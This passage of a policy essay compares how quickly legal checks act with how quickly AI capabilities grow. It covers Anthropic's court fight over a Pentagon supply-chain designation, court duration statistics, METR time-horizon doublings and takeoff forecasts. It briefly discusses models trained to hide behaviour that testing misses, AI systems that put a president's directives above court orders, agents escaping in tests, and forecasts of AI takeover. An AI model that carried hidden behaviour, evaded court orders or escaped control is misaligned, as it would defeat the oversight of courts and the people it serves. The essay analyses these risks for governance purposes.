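| 9 March | Anthropic sues | Anthropic petitions the D.C. Circuit |
| 26 March | Judge grants a preliminary injunction but delays it for seven days | – |
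| 2 April | Government appeals to the Ninth Circuit | – |
| 8 April | – | Court refuses a stay but speeds up the case |
| 27 April | Ninth Circuit pauses the appeal to wait for the Washington case | – |
| 19 May | – | Judges hear argument |
| 27 August | Judge rules for Anthropic and makes the injunction permanent | – |
| 25 September | – | Court rules for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
| 13 October | – | Anthropic asks the full court to rehear the case |

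### 34 days to an injunction

In California, the response time was 34 days, from the president's post to the end of the seven-day delay. Anthropic took ten of those days to prepare its case, and the judge, Rita Lin, took 17 days to rule on the injunction. There was no detection lag, because the president and the defence secretary announced their decisions on social media. Hegseth's ultimatum had given the company three days' warning. Anthropic filed its request with six sworn declarations and 27 exhibits, and Lin scheduled the first conference for the following afternoon.

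The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) found that the government was probably punishing Anthropic for criticising it in the press, which would violate the First Amendment. Judge Lin pointed out that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it could have stopped using Claude. The government's measures went much further. They would have barred the National Endowment for the Arts from using Claude to design a website, and made a company that used Claude for customer service ineligible for defence contracts.

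The bans had already done some damage by the time Lin ruled. More than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic, worried about the designation, and one partner had switched to a competitor's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and several billion dollars of its total revenue for 2026. The government did not rebut these figures. Even so, a month's delay was short enough for the injunction to make a difference. Anthropic continued to sell to most of its customers, and its valuation rose.

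The injunction restored the situation as it was on 27 February, before the posts. It did not require the Pentagon to use Claude, and it left every agency free to choose another supplier by lawful means.

Lin's final ruling in August confirmed most of her earlier findings. She also held that the government had denied Anthropic a fair process and exceeded the statute it relied on. But she rejected the claim closest to the steel case, that the president had no power to order every agency to stop using Anthropic's products. She cited the steel decision's rule that a president needs authority from Congress or the Constitution, and found that Anthropic had not shown that he clearly lacked it. Anthropic won mainly because of the government's motive and the way it had acted, so a court might have upheld the same order if a president had given it quietly and for reasons the court accepted.

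### Why the D.C. Circuit disagreed

The D.C. Circuit refused a stay in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) 13 days after Lin's injunction. The judges said the case raised "novel and difficult questions" and decided on the balance of harms alone, without trying to predict who would win. They accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but thought it was mainly financial. They weighed this against making the military, during an active armed conflict, prolong its dealings with a supplier it no longer wanted.

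The two courts disagreed partly because their cases differed in scope. The D.C. Circuit's case concerned only work for the Pentagon, where courts traditionally defer to the government most, while Lin's also covered a government-wide ban and a boycott by defence contractors. The courts also assessed the harm to Anthropic differently. Lin treated the punishment of speech as a constitutional injury that money could not repair. The D.C. Circuit saw no evidence that Anthropic had stopped speaking out, so it counted only the lost business.

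The D.C. Circuit moved quickly at first, hearing argument 41 days after it refused the stay. Two of the three judges seemed sceptical of Anthropic's case, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The case then slowed. The judges asked for more written arguments, Anthropic filed a second petition, and the court combined the two petitions and took another round of briefs that lasted until August. The ruling came 129 days after the hearing.

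The majority found that the Pentagon had acted lawfully. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Karen Henderson dissented. A month earlier, Lin had found that Anthropic could not reach, change or shut down a model after delivering it, and that the Pentagon and outside firms tested each new version first. Lin also noted that the government now conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

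These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a developer that cannot touch a delivered model could still have trained it beforehand to behave in a certain way, and tests might miss that. This is true of every developer, so the case for singling out Anthropic depended on whether the government had good reason to distrust it. Lin thought the evidence suggested it did not. A senior Pentagon official had told Anthropic on 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. The D.C. Circuit gave more weight than Lin did to the defence secretary's judgment about risks from a new technology.

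Governments have a legitimate interest in excluding a supplier that might sabotage a military AI system. A designation can take effect almost at once, and it would be a useful legal check on a company that built secret loyalties into its models. An administration could also use it to punish a company for refusing to help monitor citizens. Heavy deference from the courts would keep the legitimate use available but make this abuse easier. Requiring strong evidence would protect critics but might delay a real emergency measure, because hidden behaviour in a model is difficult to prove.

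By late 2026 the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its own work, but Lin's ruling still blocked the wider bans. The Ninth Circuit appeal was still open in October, and by 20 November the D.C. Circuit had not decided whether to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

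Almost nine months after the president's post, the courts had not finally decided whether the designation was lawful. At METR's current doubling time, the best models' time horizon would grow more than fivefold in that period. Anthropic's protection depended almost entirely on the interim order, and where it failed to get one, the Pentagon could carry on with its plans. In March the department had told its units to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, a deadline that would have passed more than three weeks before the D.C. Circuit ruled. If the full court sides with Anthropic, it can cancel the designation, but by then the Pentagon may have rebuilt its systems around a competitor's model and have little reason to switch back.

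### Gradual and hidden gains in power

An injunction works best against an act that is easy to describe. Lin could identify three measures, name the officials responsible and order them to restore the position of 27 February. When a company or government gains power gradually, it is much harder for a judge to identify specific acts to reverse.

Suppose a government department uses one company's AI system to sort its incoming cases, then to recommend decisions, and two years later to make most of them. Each contract follows the normal purchasing rules. The company or the department's head might end up with enormous influence over how the state treats people, although no single step was clearly unlawful. A judge asked to restore the previous position would have to choose which earlier stage to return to. Blocking the latest contract would leave the earlier ones in place.

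A plaintiff would also struggle to show irreparable harm. Courts look for harm to the particular plaintiff before the case ends, but the growing risk that one organisation will control too much is spread across everybody. In the Washington case, the judges reminded even Anthropic, which the government had named in public, that it had to show a "substantial probability" that it had a right to sue.

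Rival companies are more obvious plaintiffs, but their harm is mostly lost sales. The D.C. Circuit counted Anthropic's financial losses as irreparable only because the company could not recover them from the government if it won. A company suing a private competitor can usually ask for damages, so a judge has less reason to step in early. The ordinary test does not account well for the possibility that damages might arrive after the competitor's lead has become permanent. A judge could treat the permanent loss of competition as irreparable, but would need convincing evidence that it was about to happen, and even AI researchers disagree about whether it is.

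Outsiders cannot ask a judge to stop an act they don't know about. Anthropic saw the internal documents behind its designation only after it sued, including a four-page memo containing the government's entire justification. But a court can order the government to hand over its records only once there is a case, and Anthropic had one because the government had announced what it was doing.

The announcements were also Lin's best evidence of motive. The president called Anthropic's employees "Leftwing nut jobs", and Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal". The Pentagon memo cited the company's "hostile manner through the press". An official who wanted to punish an AI company and had better legal advice could let its contracts lapse one at a time and cite price or performance. The company might suspect retaliation, but convincing a judge would probably take much longer than 17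 days. People planning to take power would have even more reason to hide their motives.

Courts could respond faster to such cases if legislators gave them specific rules to enforce. If a law required an agency to publish a notice before letting an AI system make decisions without human review, a missing notice would be a clear violation, and a judge could order the agency to stop until it complied. The law could also say who may sue. Without such a law, a plaintiff would have to prove that the agency's growing reliance on one supplier was dangerous, which is a much harder argument to win in an emergency hearing.

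### The people who carry out a ruling

In both the steel case and Anthropic's, the judges directed their orders at the officials who would have carried out the president's decision. Judge Lin explained that the president was not a party to Anthropic's case and that she did not need to bind him, because stopping the agencies was enough. A court can limit a president this way without confronting him directly, as long as the officials obey the court when it and the president disagree.

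The government appealed the injunction but never asked for an emergency stay, and it complied for more than five months. Lin cited this in August when she refused to delay her final order by a week, saying the government had had plenty of time to point out any harm and had not done so.

The same officials had carried out the president's order just as readily. The central purchasing agency said on the day of the post that it was suspending access to Claude. An internal State Department message told staff "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". Lin found that eight civilian agencies had unlawfully ended their use of Anthropic's products, most within hours. Nothing in her account suggests that any of them first asked whether the order was legal. Most of these officials seem to have followed whatever instruction was in force, first the president's order and then the injunction.

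Officials can also obey a ruling while getting much of what they wanted in other ways. The Pentagon kept its second designation because the California injunction did not cover it. Hegseth had signed both designations on the same day, so he was not trying to get round the injunction, but another official could do the same deliberately. An agency could issue one ban under several laws, or replace a blocked ban with a slightly different one, much as Meta did with its fee for rival chatbots on WhatsApp.

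Lin issued a permanent injunction to prevent a repeat, partly because cancelling the designation alone would not have kept agencies from going back to the president's directive. The government had argued that she didn't need to issue one because it had already stopped, but it would not make a binding promise.

Officials comply with court orders less reliably elsewhere. The legal publication Lawfare, which carried Morse's article, tracks government non-compliance in habeas corpus cases, in which people challenge their detention. Someone in detention can lose much more from a few days' delay than a company with billions in revenue and a large legal team.

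Judges can fine or jail officials for contempt if they disobey a court order, so an official has a personal reason to refuse an unlawful instruction. AI systems could weaken that deterrent. If they handled purchasing and network access in every agency, a president's order could take effect everywhere within minutes, before any employee had read it. An injunction would then reach far fewer managers, and some might no longer know how to make the systems follow it. If the systems put the president's directives first, as in Forethought's scenario, a judge could still threaten the managers with jail, but the threat would not change how the software behaved.

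AI systems could also improve compliance. A system that reliably followed court orders would apply an injunction in every office at once, without the misunderstandings and deliberate delays common in large organisations, and a judge could check its logs to see what it had done. Whether AI improves or worsens compliance depends on who writes the system's instructions and whether a court can inspect them. An agency's purchasing contract is a good place to settle both questions, because a judge who first asks about them during an emergency will have to rely on answers from the people the injunction is meant to restrain.

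## Typical durations, and what separates slow responses from fast ones

The legal checks described so far took from two days to more than nine years to bind anyone, and some never did. But lawsuits and laws often become famous because they were unusually slow or quick, so ordinary cases are a useful comparison.

### How long ordinary cases take

Dividing a duration by the doubling time gives the number of times AI capability would double while the process ran. The table uses doubling times of seven months, the long-run figure from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* by Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), and 3.6 months, METR's latest estimate.

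| Process | Sample | Typical duration | Doublings at 7 months | Doublings at 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government monopoly suit, complaint to end of trial-court case | 6 suits filed 1969–2023 | Median 60 months | 8.6 | 16.7 |
| Court challenge to a merger, complaint to decision | 2 cases, about 2019–2020 | Average 204 days | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| Civil appeal, excluding prisoners' petitions | 6,965 cases, year to September 2025 | Median 11.5 months | 1.6 | 3.2 |
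| Appeal from a federal agency | 2,454 cases, same year | Median 13.7 months | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| Request made directly to an appeals court | 2,608 cases, same year | Median 1.7 months | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Federal agency rule | 16 rules, 2009 study | Average about 4 years | 6.9 | 13.3 |

Monopoly suits are too rare for reliable averages. Equitable Growth (2019), a Washington think tank, counted all the civil antitrust cases that the two federal agencies brought over conduct other than mergers. The agencies brought 10.8 a year between 1999 and 2008 and 7.5 a year in the following decade, and only some of these were monopoly suits. The 60-month median comes from the six suits against IBM, AT&T, Microsoft, Google (twice) and Meta. The IBM suit took 156 months, which makes the group look slower than recent practice. The four suits filed since 1998 each took between 44 and 62 months, so about five years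 is a fair estimate for a contested case today, not counting any appeal.

Merger cases are much faster. The two court challenges in the table took 204 days on average, according to JD Supra, a site that publishes law firms' analyses. The sample is tiny, and the figure leaves out the agency's investigation before it sues. In the United States, the first waiting period for a merger review is normally 30 days. In the EU, the Commission has 25 working days for a first review and 90 more for an in-depth one, with some extensions.

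The best data on duration are for appeals. U.S. Courts reports that federal appeals courts, excluding the specialised Federal Circuit, decided 24,318 cases on the merits in the year to September 2025, at a median of 9.9 months. The median ranged from 4.6 months in the Eighth Circuit, in the Midwest, to 15.3 in the Second, which includes New York. It was 11.8 months in the D.C. Circuit, which hears many of the cases about federal power.

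These medians understate how long a major appeal takes, because judges decide most cases without a hearing. U.S. Courts recorded 264 civil appeals in the D.C. Circuit, excluding prisoners' petitions, and judges heard argument in 95 of them. The median times for argued cases were 6.8 months for written briefs, another 3.6 months until the hearing and 5.9 months for the opinion. Adding these medians gives an approximate total of 16 months, compared with 10.7 for all 264 cases. If the court hears the Google search appeal on 9 December 2026, as the parties asked, and takes a typical time to write its opinion, it will rule in about June 2027, 80 months after the complaint.

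The Microsoft case reached an appeal decision quickly by comparison, 37 months after the first filing in the trial court. The median for civil cases that reach an appeals court is 30.4 months, so the Microsoft case did not take much longer, given its size.

The D.C. Circuit ruled on Anthropic's petition against the Pentagon in 200 days, less than half the 13.7-month median that U.S. Courts gives for appeals from agencies. Only requests that go directly to an appeals court, such as a petition asking it to correct a trial judge before the case ends, usually move much faster than that. Their median in the U.S. Courts figures is 1.7 months, so appeals judges can respond in weeks, but they heard argument in only 17 of the 2,608 cases. Many such requests fail without a long opinion, so the median is probably not a realistic estimate for a difficult case about AI.

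Members introduced more than 16,000 bills in the Congress of 2023 and 2024, and 274 became law, fewer than 2%. That rate understates a little how often proposals become law, because Congress often folds a bill's text into a larger one. Statistics on how long successful bills take also understate the time. Bills lapse every two years, so any that passes is recorded as taking less than about 24 months, even if its sponsors had been reintroducing it for a decade.

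Agencies are slow too when they have to follow the full procedure for writing a rule. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office studied 16 federal rules and found that they took about four years on average, ranging from one year to nearly 14. The sample was small, but the average suggests that giving an agency power to write rules would not by itself let the law keep up with AI.

### The cases side by side

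In the next table, the start is the complaint, the proposal of a law, or the public act that prompted the response. The first binding effect is the date when the check first required someone to act differently. If there has been no binding effect, the table gives the time until the case ended or, for a case still open, until December 2026.

| Case | Start | First binding effect | Final resolution | Months | Doublings at 7 months | Doublings at 3.6 months |
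|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Complaint, January 1969 | None | Dropped, January 1982 | 156 | 22.3 | 43.3 |
| AT&T | Complaint, November 1974 | Breakup, January 1984 | Settlement upheld, February 1983 | 109 | 15.6 | 30.3 |
| FTC v. Meta | Complaint, December 2020 | None | Appeal open | 72 | 10.3 | 20.0 |
| Google search | Complaint, October 2020 | Judgment, December 2025 | Appeals open | 62 | 8.9 | 17.2 |
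| Microsoft | Complaint, May 1998 | Settlement, November 2002 | Last appeal, June 2004 | 54 | 7.7 | 15.0 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Proposal, April 2021 | Duties apply, August 2025 | Enforceable from August 2026 | 51 | 7.3 | 14.2 |
| Google advertising | Complaint, January 2023 | Remedies ruling, September 2026 | Appeal possible | 44 | 6.3 | 12.2 |
| Digital Markets Act | Proposal, December 2020 | Duties apply, March 2024 | First fines, April 2025 | 39 | 5.6 | 10.8 |
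| New York's RAISE Act | Bill, March 2025 | Duties due, January 2027 | Not yet in force | 22 | 3.1 | 6.1 |
| Microsoft–OpenAI review | Call for comments, December 2023 | None | Closed, March 2025 | 15 | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| California's SB 53 | Bill, January 2025 | Duties apply, January 2026 | In force | 12 | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| Emergency tariffs | First tariffs, February 2025 | Supreme Court ruling, February 2026 | Same ruling | 12 | 1.7 | 3.3 |
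| WhatsApp, European Commission | Ban on rivals, October 2025 | Interim order, June 2026 | Case open | 8 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| WhatsApp, Italy | Ban on rivals, October 2025 | Interim order, December 2025 | Case open | 2.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Steel seizure | Seizure, April 1952 | Supreme Court ruling, June 1952 | Same ruling | 1.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| USA PATRIOT Act | Attacks, September 2001 | Signature, October 2001 | Most powers permanent, March 2006 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
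| Anthropic v. Pentagon, California | President's post, February 2026 | Injunction, April 2026 | Appeal open | 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Bank rescue | Treasury proposal, September 2008 | Signature, October 2008 | Same law | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Pentagon Papers | First article, June 1971 | Restraining order, two days later | Supreme Court ruling, June 1971 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Every response that took effect within eight months was an interim order, an emergency ruling or a statute passed in a crisis. Monopoly suits took at least three and a half years to bind the defendant, and ordinary statutes took at least about a year to apply. Merger challenges are a partial exception because they take just under seven months even though the court holds a real trial.

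The table still understates the response time in the monopoly cases, because it leaves out the time before the complaint. Officials were collecting documents about AT&T 11 months before they sued, and the FTC sued Facebook more than eight years after Facebook bought Instagram. The table omits the chip-access rule of November 2026 because outsiders cannot tell when work on it began, as the Commerce Department did not have to publish a proposal first.

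### Checking the doublings against measured progress

By December 2026 the Google search case had been running for 74 months. If the time horizon of the best AI models doubled every seven months, it would have doubled 10.6 times over that period, growing about 1,500-fold. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, it would have doubled 20.6 times, growing about 1.5 million-fold.

GPT-3 was the leading model when the Justice Department sued Google. It had a time horizon of about nine seconds, according to Wikipedia's *METR*, which collects METR's results in a table. The best public models reached 27 hours in November 2026, which is 97,200 seconds, or 10,800 times as long. The number of doublings is

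log₂(97,200 / 9) ≈ 13.4

which means one doubling about every five and a half months of the Google case.

The horizon grew faster after GPT-4, which was released in March 2023. From GPT-3 to GPT-4 it went from nine seconds to about three and a half minutes, or 4.5 doublings at roughly seven and a half months each. The remaining 8.9 doublings took 44 months, or about five months each. The 3.6-month rate describes only the most recent progress, and applying it to the whole case overstates the growth more than a hundredfold. The seven-month column is closer to what happened for cases that began before 2023, while the 3.6-month column is more useful for a case that starts now, if the current pace lasts.

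This check is rough, mainly because METR did not measure GPT-3 and GPT-4 in the same way. OpenAI no longer offered the original GPT-3 when METR ran its tests, so METR used the closest available model, which OpenAI had advertised as equivalent. The tasks at GPT-3's level were tiny, such as picking out which of four files was a shell script, which takes a person three seconds. Tasks that took under a minute came from a different collection than the longer ones, and models' success rates jumped at the boundary between the two collections, which falls between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

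METR has since changed its tasks twice. When it expanded them in January 2026, it did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, partly because this would have required substantial changes to the software that lets a model use tools. METR (2026) joined these models' old scores to the new ones to estimate the long-run trend. Newsroom America reported that the November set then added tasks that take people far longer and tasks that are more open-ended. GPT-3 would fail nearly all of them, so nobody can directly compare both models on one set of tasks.

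The doublings also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human working time. He found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans about two minutes and those that take 30. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. About three of the 13 doublings since GPT-3 fall in that easy stretch.

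These problems probably do not change the broad result. Even if the ratio between the two horizons were wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the total would still be between 10 and 17 doublings. The choice of success rate also makes little difference. In Wikipedia's table, the horizon doubled about 12 times between GPT-3 and Claude Opus 4.6 at the 50 per cent level and about 11 times at the 80 per cent level.

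### What makes a response fast

The fast responses share several features, but most have all of them, so it is hard to tell how much each one contributes.

One feature of fast responses is that the legal authority already existed. The Italian competition authority could act against Meta in weeks because it was applying a long-established law, while the EU had to pass the Digital Markets Act before it could open a case under it. Congress did create new authority quickly in 2001 and 2008, but it was working from powers and plans that officials had already drafted.

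The legal authority also has to cover the event clearly, because a law passed in advance saves little time if people must first argue about its scope. Britain already had merger law, but the CMA spent 15 months determining whether it applied to Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. The EU's AI Office faces a similar dispute over whether the AI Act covers the tests in which AI agents escaped.

Fast responses also followed a visible event that somebody wanted to complain about. The president's post about Anthropic and Meta's ban on rival chatbots were both public, and the companies they hurt had lawyers. Facebook's purchase of Instagram was public too, but that was not enough to bring a fast response. The purchase did not look like an emergency, and most users carried on as before.

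Authorities could also respond faster when they could identify a specific act and order someone to stop it. Truman's administration had to give back the steel mills, and Meta had to restore its earlier terms. In the two Google cases, undoing the effects of the illegal conduct was much harder than banning it, and the judges took more than a year after their liability rulings to choose remedies. An order to restore the previous position avoids most of that work, but it is only useful when there is a recent position worth restoring.

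Fact-finding takes much of the time in monopoly cases. Of the 62 months between the Google search complaint and the judgment, pretrial work took almost 35. The steel case needed very little evidence because it depended on a question of law. An interim order needs only a preliminary finding.

Narrowing a dispute can save little time. In 2019 the Justice Department challenged a merger between the aluminium companies Novelis and Aleris, and the two sides agreed to let an arbitrator decide only how to define the market. JD Supra reports that the arbitrator ruled 188 days after the complaint, just 16 days faster than the average for two merger cases decided in court. The parties took 173 days to reach the hearing, compared with 131 in court, and the hearing was about as long as a court's. But the decision came about 15 days after the hearing started, compared with about 73 in court. This is only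 one arbitration, but it suggests that courts could save weeks by writing shorter decisions and that lawyers will use all the time they get to prepare.

Funding and staffing probably matter too. According to Equitable Growth, the two antitrust agencies had 18 per cent less funding in 2018 than in 2010, after inflation, while merger filings rose by nearly 80 per cent. The agencies kept bringing around 40 merger cases a year. More staff might shorten investigations, particularly the years before a complaint. But the same agencies finish merger cases in months and monopoly cases in years, so underfunding cannot be the main reason monopoly cases take longer.

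A better explanation for the difference in speed is whom delay hurts. Two companies that want to merge usually cannot do so until the review is over, and a long delay may kill the deal even if they would have won, so they have good reason to produce documents quickly and accept an early trial date. A company accused of monopoly normally keeps its monopoly until the court orders otherwise. Google could keep paying for default placement throughout the search case, and each year of delay was worth billions of dollars to it.

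Google changed its behaviour once there was an order against it, and joined the Justice Department in asking for a quick appeal. The government thought the remedies were too weak, and Google wanted them removed. An interim order creates the same pressure to move quickly much earlier, which may be as important as the protection it gives competitors.

Shifting the burden of waiting is only fair if the first decision is usually right. In the Pentagon Papers case, the government got a restraining order against the *New York Times* two days after the first article, faster than any other response in the table. The newspaper had to stop publishing the series for about two weeks before the Supreme Court ruled in its favour. A quick order against an AI company could be just as mistaken, and the company could lose customers or a place in a military contract that it might never get back. Faster first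 orders make it more important that an appeal follows within weeks, but an ordinary appeal takes nearly a year.

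## Which takeoff speeds leave time for legal checks

A year-long appeal does little harm if the market barely changes before the judges rule, but far more if ten years of AI progress happen in that time. Most legal checks could keep up with a takeoff that lasts a decade, while a one-year takeoff would leave time only for emergency orders and rules that already apply.

### Faster technology, slower institutions

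In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that every idea and invention from 1925 to 2025 had arrived by 1935. The first moon landing would have come in 1929, and the first atomic test about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

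If people had also thought, talked and learned ten times faster, the same events would just have happened sooner. But people, court calendars and election dates don't speed up along with technology, so faster technology has much the same effect as slower institutions. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to living through a century of normal technological change while awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

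If technology advanced at ten times its usual pace, a five-year monopoly suit would span 50 years of ordinary progress, roughly the time between the first electronic computers and the first popular web browsers. The Supreme Court took only 55 days to rule on the steel seizure, but even that would span a year and a half of ordinary progress.

They expect something like this because AI research effort is growing far faster than human research effort, which grows by less than 5 per cent a year. The amount of work AI systems could do grows about 25-fold a year, because each year a model of a given ability becomes about ten times cheaper to run and companies have about 2.5 times as much computing power to run it on. The difference matters little while AI does a small share of research, but once AI does as much as people do, total research effort would multiply every year. The argument depends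 on these growth rates lasting until then, and on extra thinking producing extra technology even where experiments are slow.

Davidson gave a similar figure in *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, an interview with Gultasli for the European Center for Populism Studies. He thinks technology may eventually advance perhaps ten times faster than it has historically, and that political crises may speed up about as much, though he said he could not fully defend the argument there. The claim about crises seems weaker to me than the one about technology, since troops still have to travel and leaders still have to persuade their allies.

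Progress would also be uneven. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the biggest gains in fields that mostly need reasoning and simulation, such as mathematics and computer science, and smaller gains where researchers have to run long or expensive experiments, as in drug development. AI research and hacking are among the faster fields. A company could therefore gain an enormous advantage in software while factories, hospitals and government offices changed at their usual speed, and a judge might see little sign of an emergency.

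### What forecasters expect

Some of the earliest predicted dates come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. A company with such AI would rather dismiss all its human researchers, even the best in the world, than give up the AI. The group also saw a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

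The biggest influence on the forecasters was METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. They calculated that AI itself had sped up progress 1.7-fold. Three months earlier, the chance of such a large effect by November was less than 4 per cent in even their most aggressive model.

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts substantially in both directions. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025), published in December, predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that by April, Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median date for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. For a legislator who started drafting a bill in December, the apparent deadline would have become about a year and a half earlier by April.

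Legislators have until takeoff starts to prepare, and how long it lasts limits what anyone can do after that. *AI 2027* described a takeoff of about a year, from full automation of coding to superintelligence. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 if progress continued at 65 per cent of the scenario's pace.

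*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives very fast takeoffs a lower probability than before because it accounts for the time companies need to retrain models with new algorithms. One of the forecasters, Brendan Halstead, also set a minimum takeoff length of six months in a quarter of his simulations, in case AI research has steps that can't be sped up. All these forecasts assume the fastest technically feasible pace, so they leave out any slowdown caused by laws.

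Davidson and Tom Houlden studied the *software intelligence explosion*, a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI software ever faster without needing more chips. Their 2025 paper *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimated about a 60 per cent chance that it would produce more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would produce more than ten years of progress in that time.

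After METR's report, Davidson reconsidered each step of this loop in *Updates from METR report* (2026). Better models do more research work, which adds to total research effort and so produces better models. He now thinks the first step, from better models to more research work, is much stronger than he used to. He changed his mind only slightly about whether extra research work helps when computing power stays fixed, because researchers need chips for their experiments. A shortage of chips might still cap progress at several times today's pace. He calls an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable" and is less confident of one than the AI Futures Project.

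Paul Christiano, whose 2018 essay argued for a slow takeoff, now expects very rapid progress soon. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. This may contradict his earlier view less than it seems to, since his definition of "slow" already allowed for extremely fast economic growth.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR studied only the automation of AI research. AI that is superhuman at that job might still need data from other fields before it could match experts there, and METR's report has no evidence on how long that would take. He also doubts that AI has made Anthropic's researchers as productive as they think. In informal polls, staff reported working up to 12 times faster. He calculates that with even a sevenfold speed-up, the company would rather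 lose 98 per cent of its researchers than its best AI models. OpenAI asked its researchers how much of their headcount or computing power they would give up to keep the latest models, and their answers imply a speed-up of only about 1.3 times.

### How long a lead takes to become decisive

A legal check works if detection, legal process and compliance all finish before the outcome is settled, or D + P + C < S. To estimate S, suppose that the outcome is settled once the leading company is G years of ordinary progress ahead of its closest follower. If the lead today is g, and the leader and the follower make a and b years of ordinary progress in each calendar year, then

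S = (G − g) / (a − b)

Here g is three months, the gap between the best open-weight model and the best public closed ones, and G is five years. The five-year figure is a guess, but a company that far behind today's leader would be using something like GPT-3, which had a time horizon of about nine seconds. If the leader makes ten years of progress in a year while the follower continues at the old pace, S, the time the gap takes to grow from g to G, is 4.75 / 9 years, or 193 days. If the leader makes the same progress in three months, a rate of 40 years per year, S is 4.75 / 39 years, or 44 days.

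The table compares these deadlines with how long legal checks have taken, counting from the complaint, bill or event that prompted each one. It assumes that outsiders notice the problem on the first day.

| Check | Past duration | Today's pace for a decade | Ten years of progress in one year | Ten years of progress in three months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time until the outcome is settled | – | 10 years or more | 193 days | 44 days |
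| Monopoly suit, without appeals | About 5 years | In time | Too late | Too late |
| Ordinary statute | 1 to 5 years | In time | Too late | Too late |
| European interim order | 68 to 237 days | In time | Italy's in time, the Commission's too late | Too late |
| Emergency court ruling | 34 to 55 days | In time | In time | Anthropic's injunction in time, the steel ruling too late |
| Statute passed in a crisis | 13 to 45 days | In time | In time | Bank rescue in time, Patriot Act a day late |
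| Rule in force that requires permission first | None | In time | In time | In time |

If today's pace continues for a decade or more and every leading company improves at a similar rate, the leader's advantage does not grow and nearly every check has time to work. Even a case as long as AT&T's, which took nine years, would finish in time. But if the leader progressed 1.9 times as fast as before, which is METR's estimate for Anthropic, and its follower stayed at the old pace, then after 63 months the lead would reach five years. A five-year suit filed on the first day would finish only three months before that, with the appeal still to come.

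Tadepalli gives a reason to think that the leaders are not pulling away like this. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 models caught up with OpenAI's and Anthropic's on public tests in autumn 2026, after he and others had stopped seeing the company as a serious competitor. That would be surprising if stronger internal models already gave the other two a lasting advantage, though DeepMind may still be behind on internal models.

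**Ten years of progress in one year.** A monopoly suit would take more than nine times too long. California's frontier AI law, the quickest ordinary statute in the comparison, would have arrived almost six months late. Italy's order on WhatsApp chatbots would have come four months early, but the European Commission's would have come six weeks late. Courts can be slow even in an emergency, as the year-long litigation over the 2025 tariffs showed.

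A shortage of chips might cap the speed-up, as Davidson suggests, which would give legal checks much more time. If the leader could make only four years of progress a year, its lead would take 19 months to reach five years, and a statute as quick as California's would be finished in time.

If AI makes ten years of progress in a few months, the deadline for legal action is 44 days, and only the injunction for Anthropic and the bank rescue were fast enough to meet it. The injunction took 34 days and concerned a publicly announced decision, and the rescue drew on an existing plan. If a three-year lead were enough to settle the outcome, the deadline would fall to 26 days and the injunction would miss it too.

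A law already in force helps in such a short takeoff only if it applies without a court case. The Digital Markets Act was in force when the Commission opened its first cases, but the first decisions took 13 months. Merger law is better suited to a fast takeoff because companies have to wait for clearance before they merge. A similar rule for AI could require a company to get approval before it lets AI systems run most of its research. The company would have to wait while the regulator reviewed the request. This would work only if the company obeyed, or if the penalty for disobeying came within weeks.

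The calculation also assumes that the follower never speeds up. If it instead went through the same takeoff once its models reached the level where the leader's takeoff began, the gap would stop growing at that point. In the one-year takeoff, a follower three months behind would start after the leader had made two and a half years of progress, so the gap would stop at half the five-year threshold. A follower six months behind would end up five years behind, which would settle the outcome. In the three-month takeoff, even a follower only three months behind would end up ten years behind.

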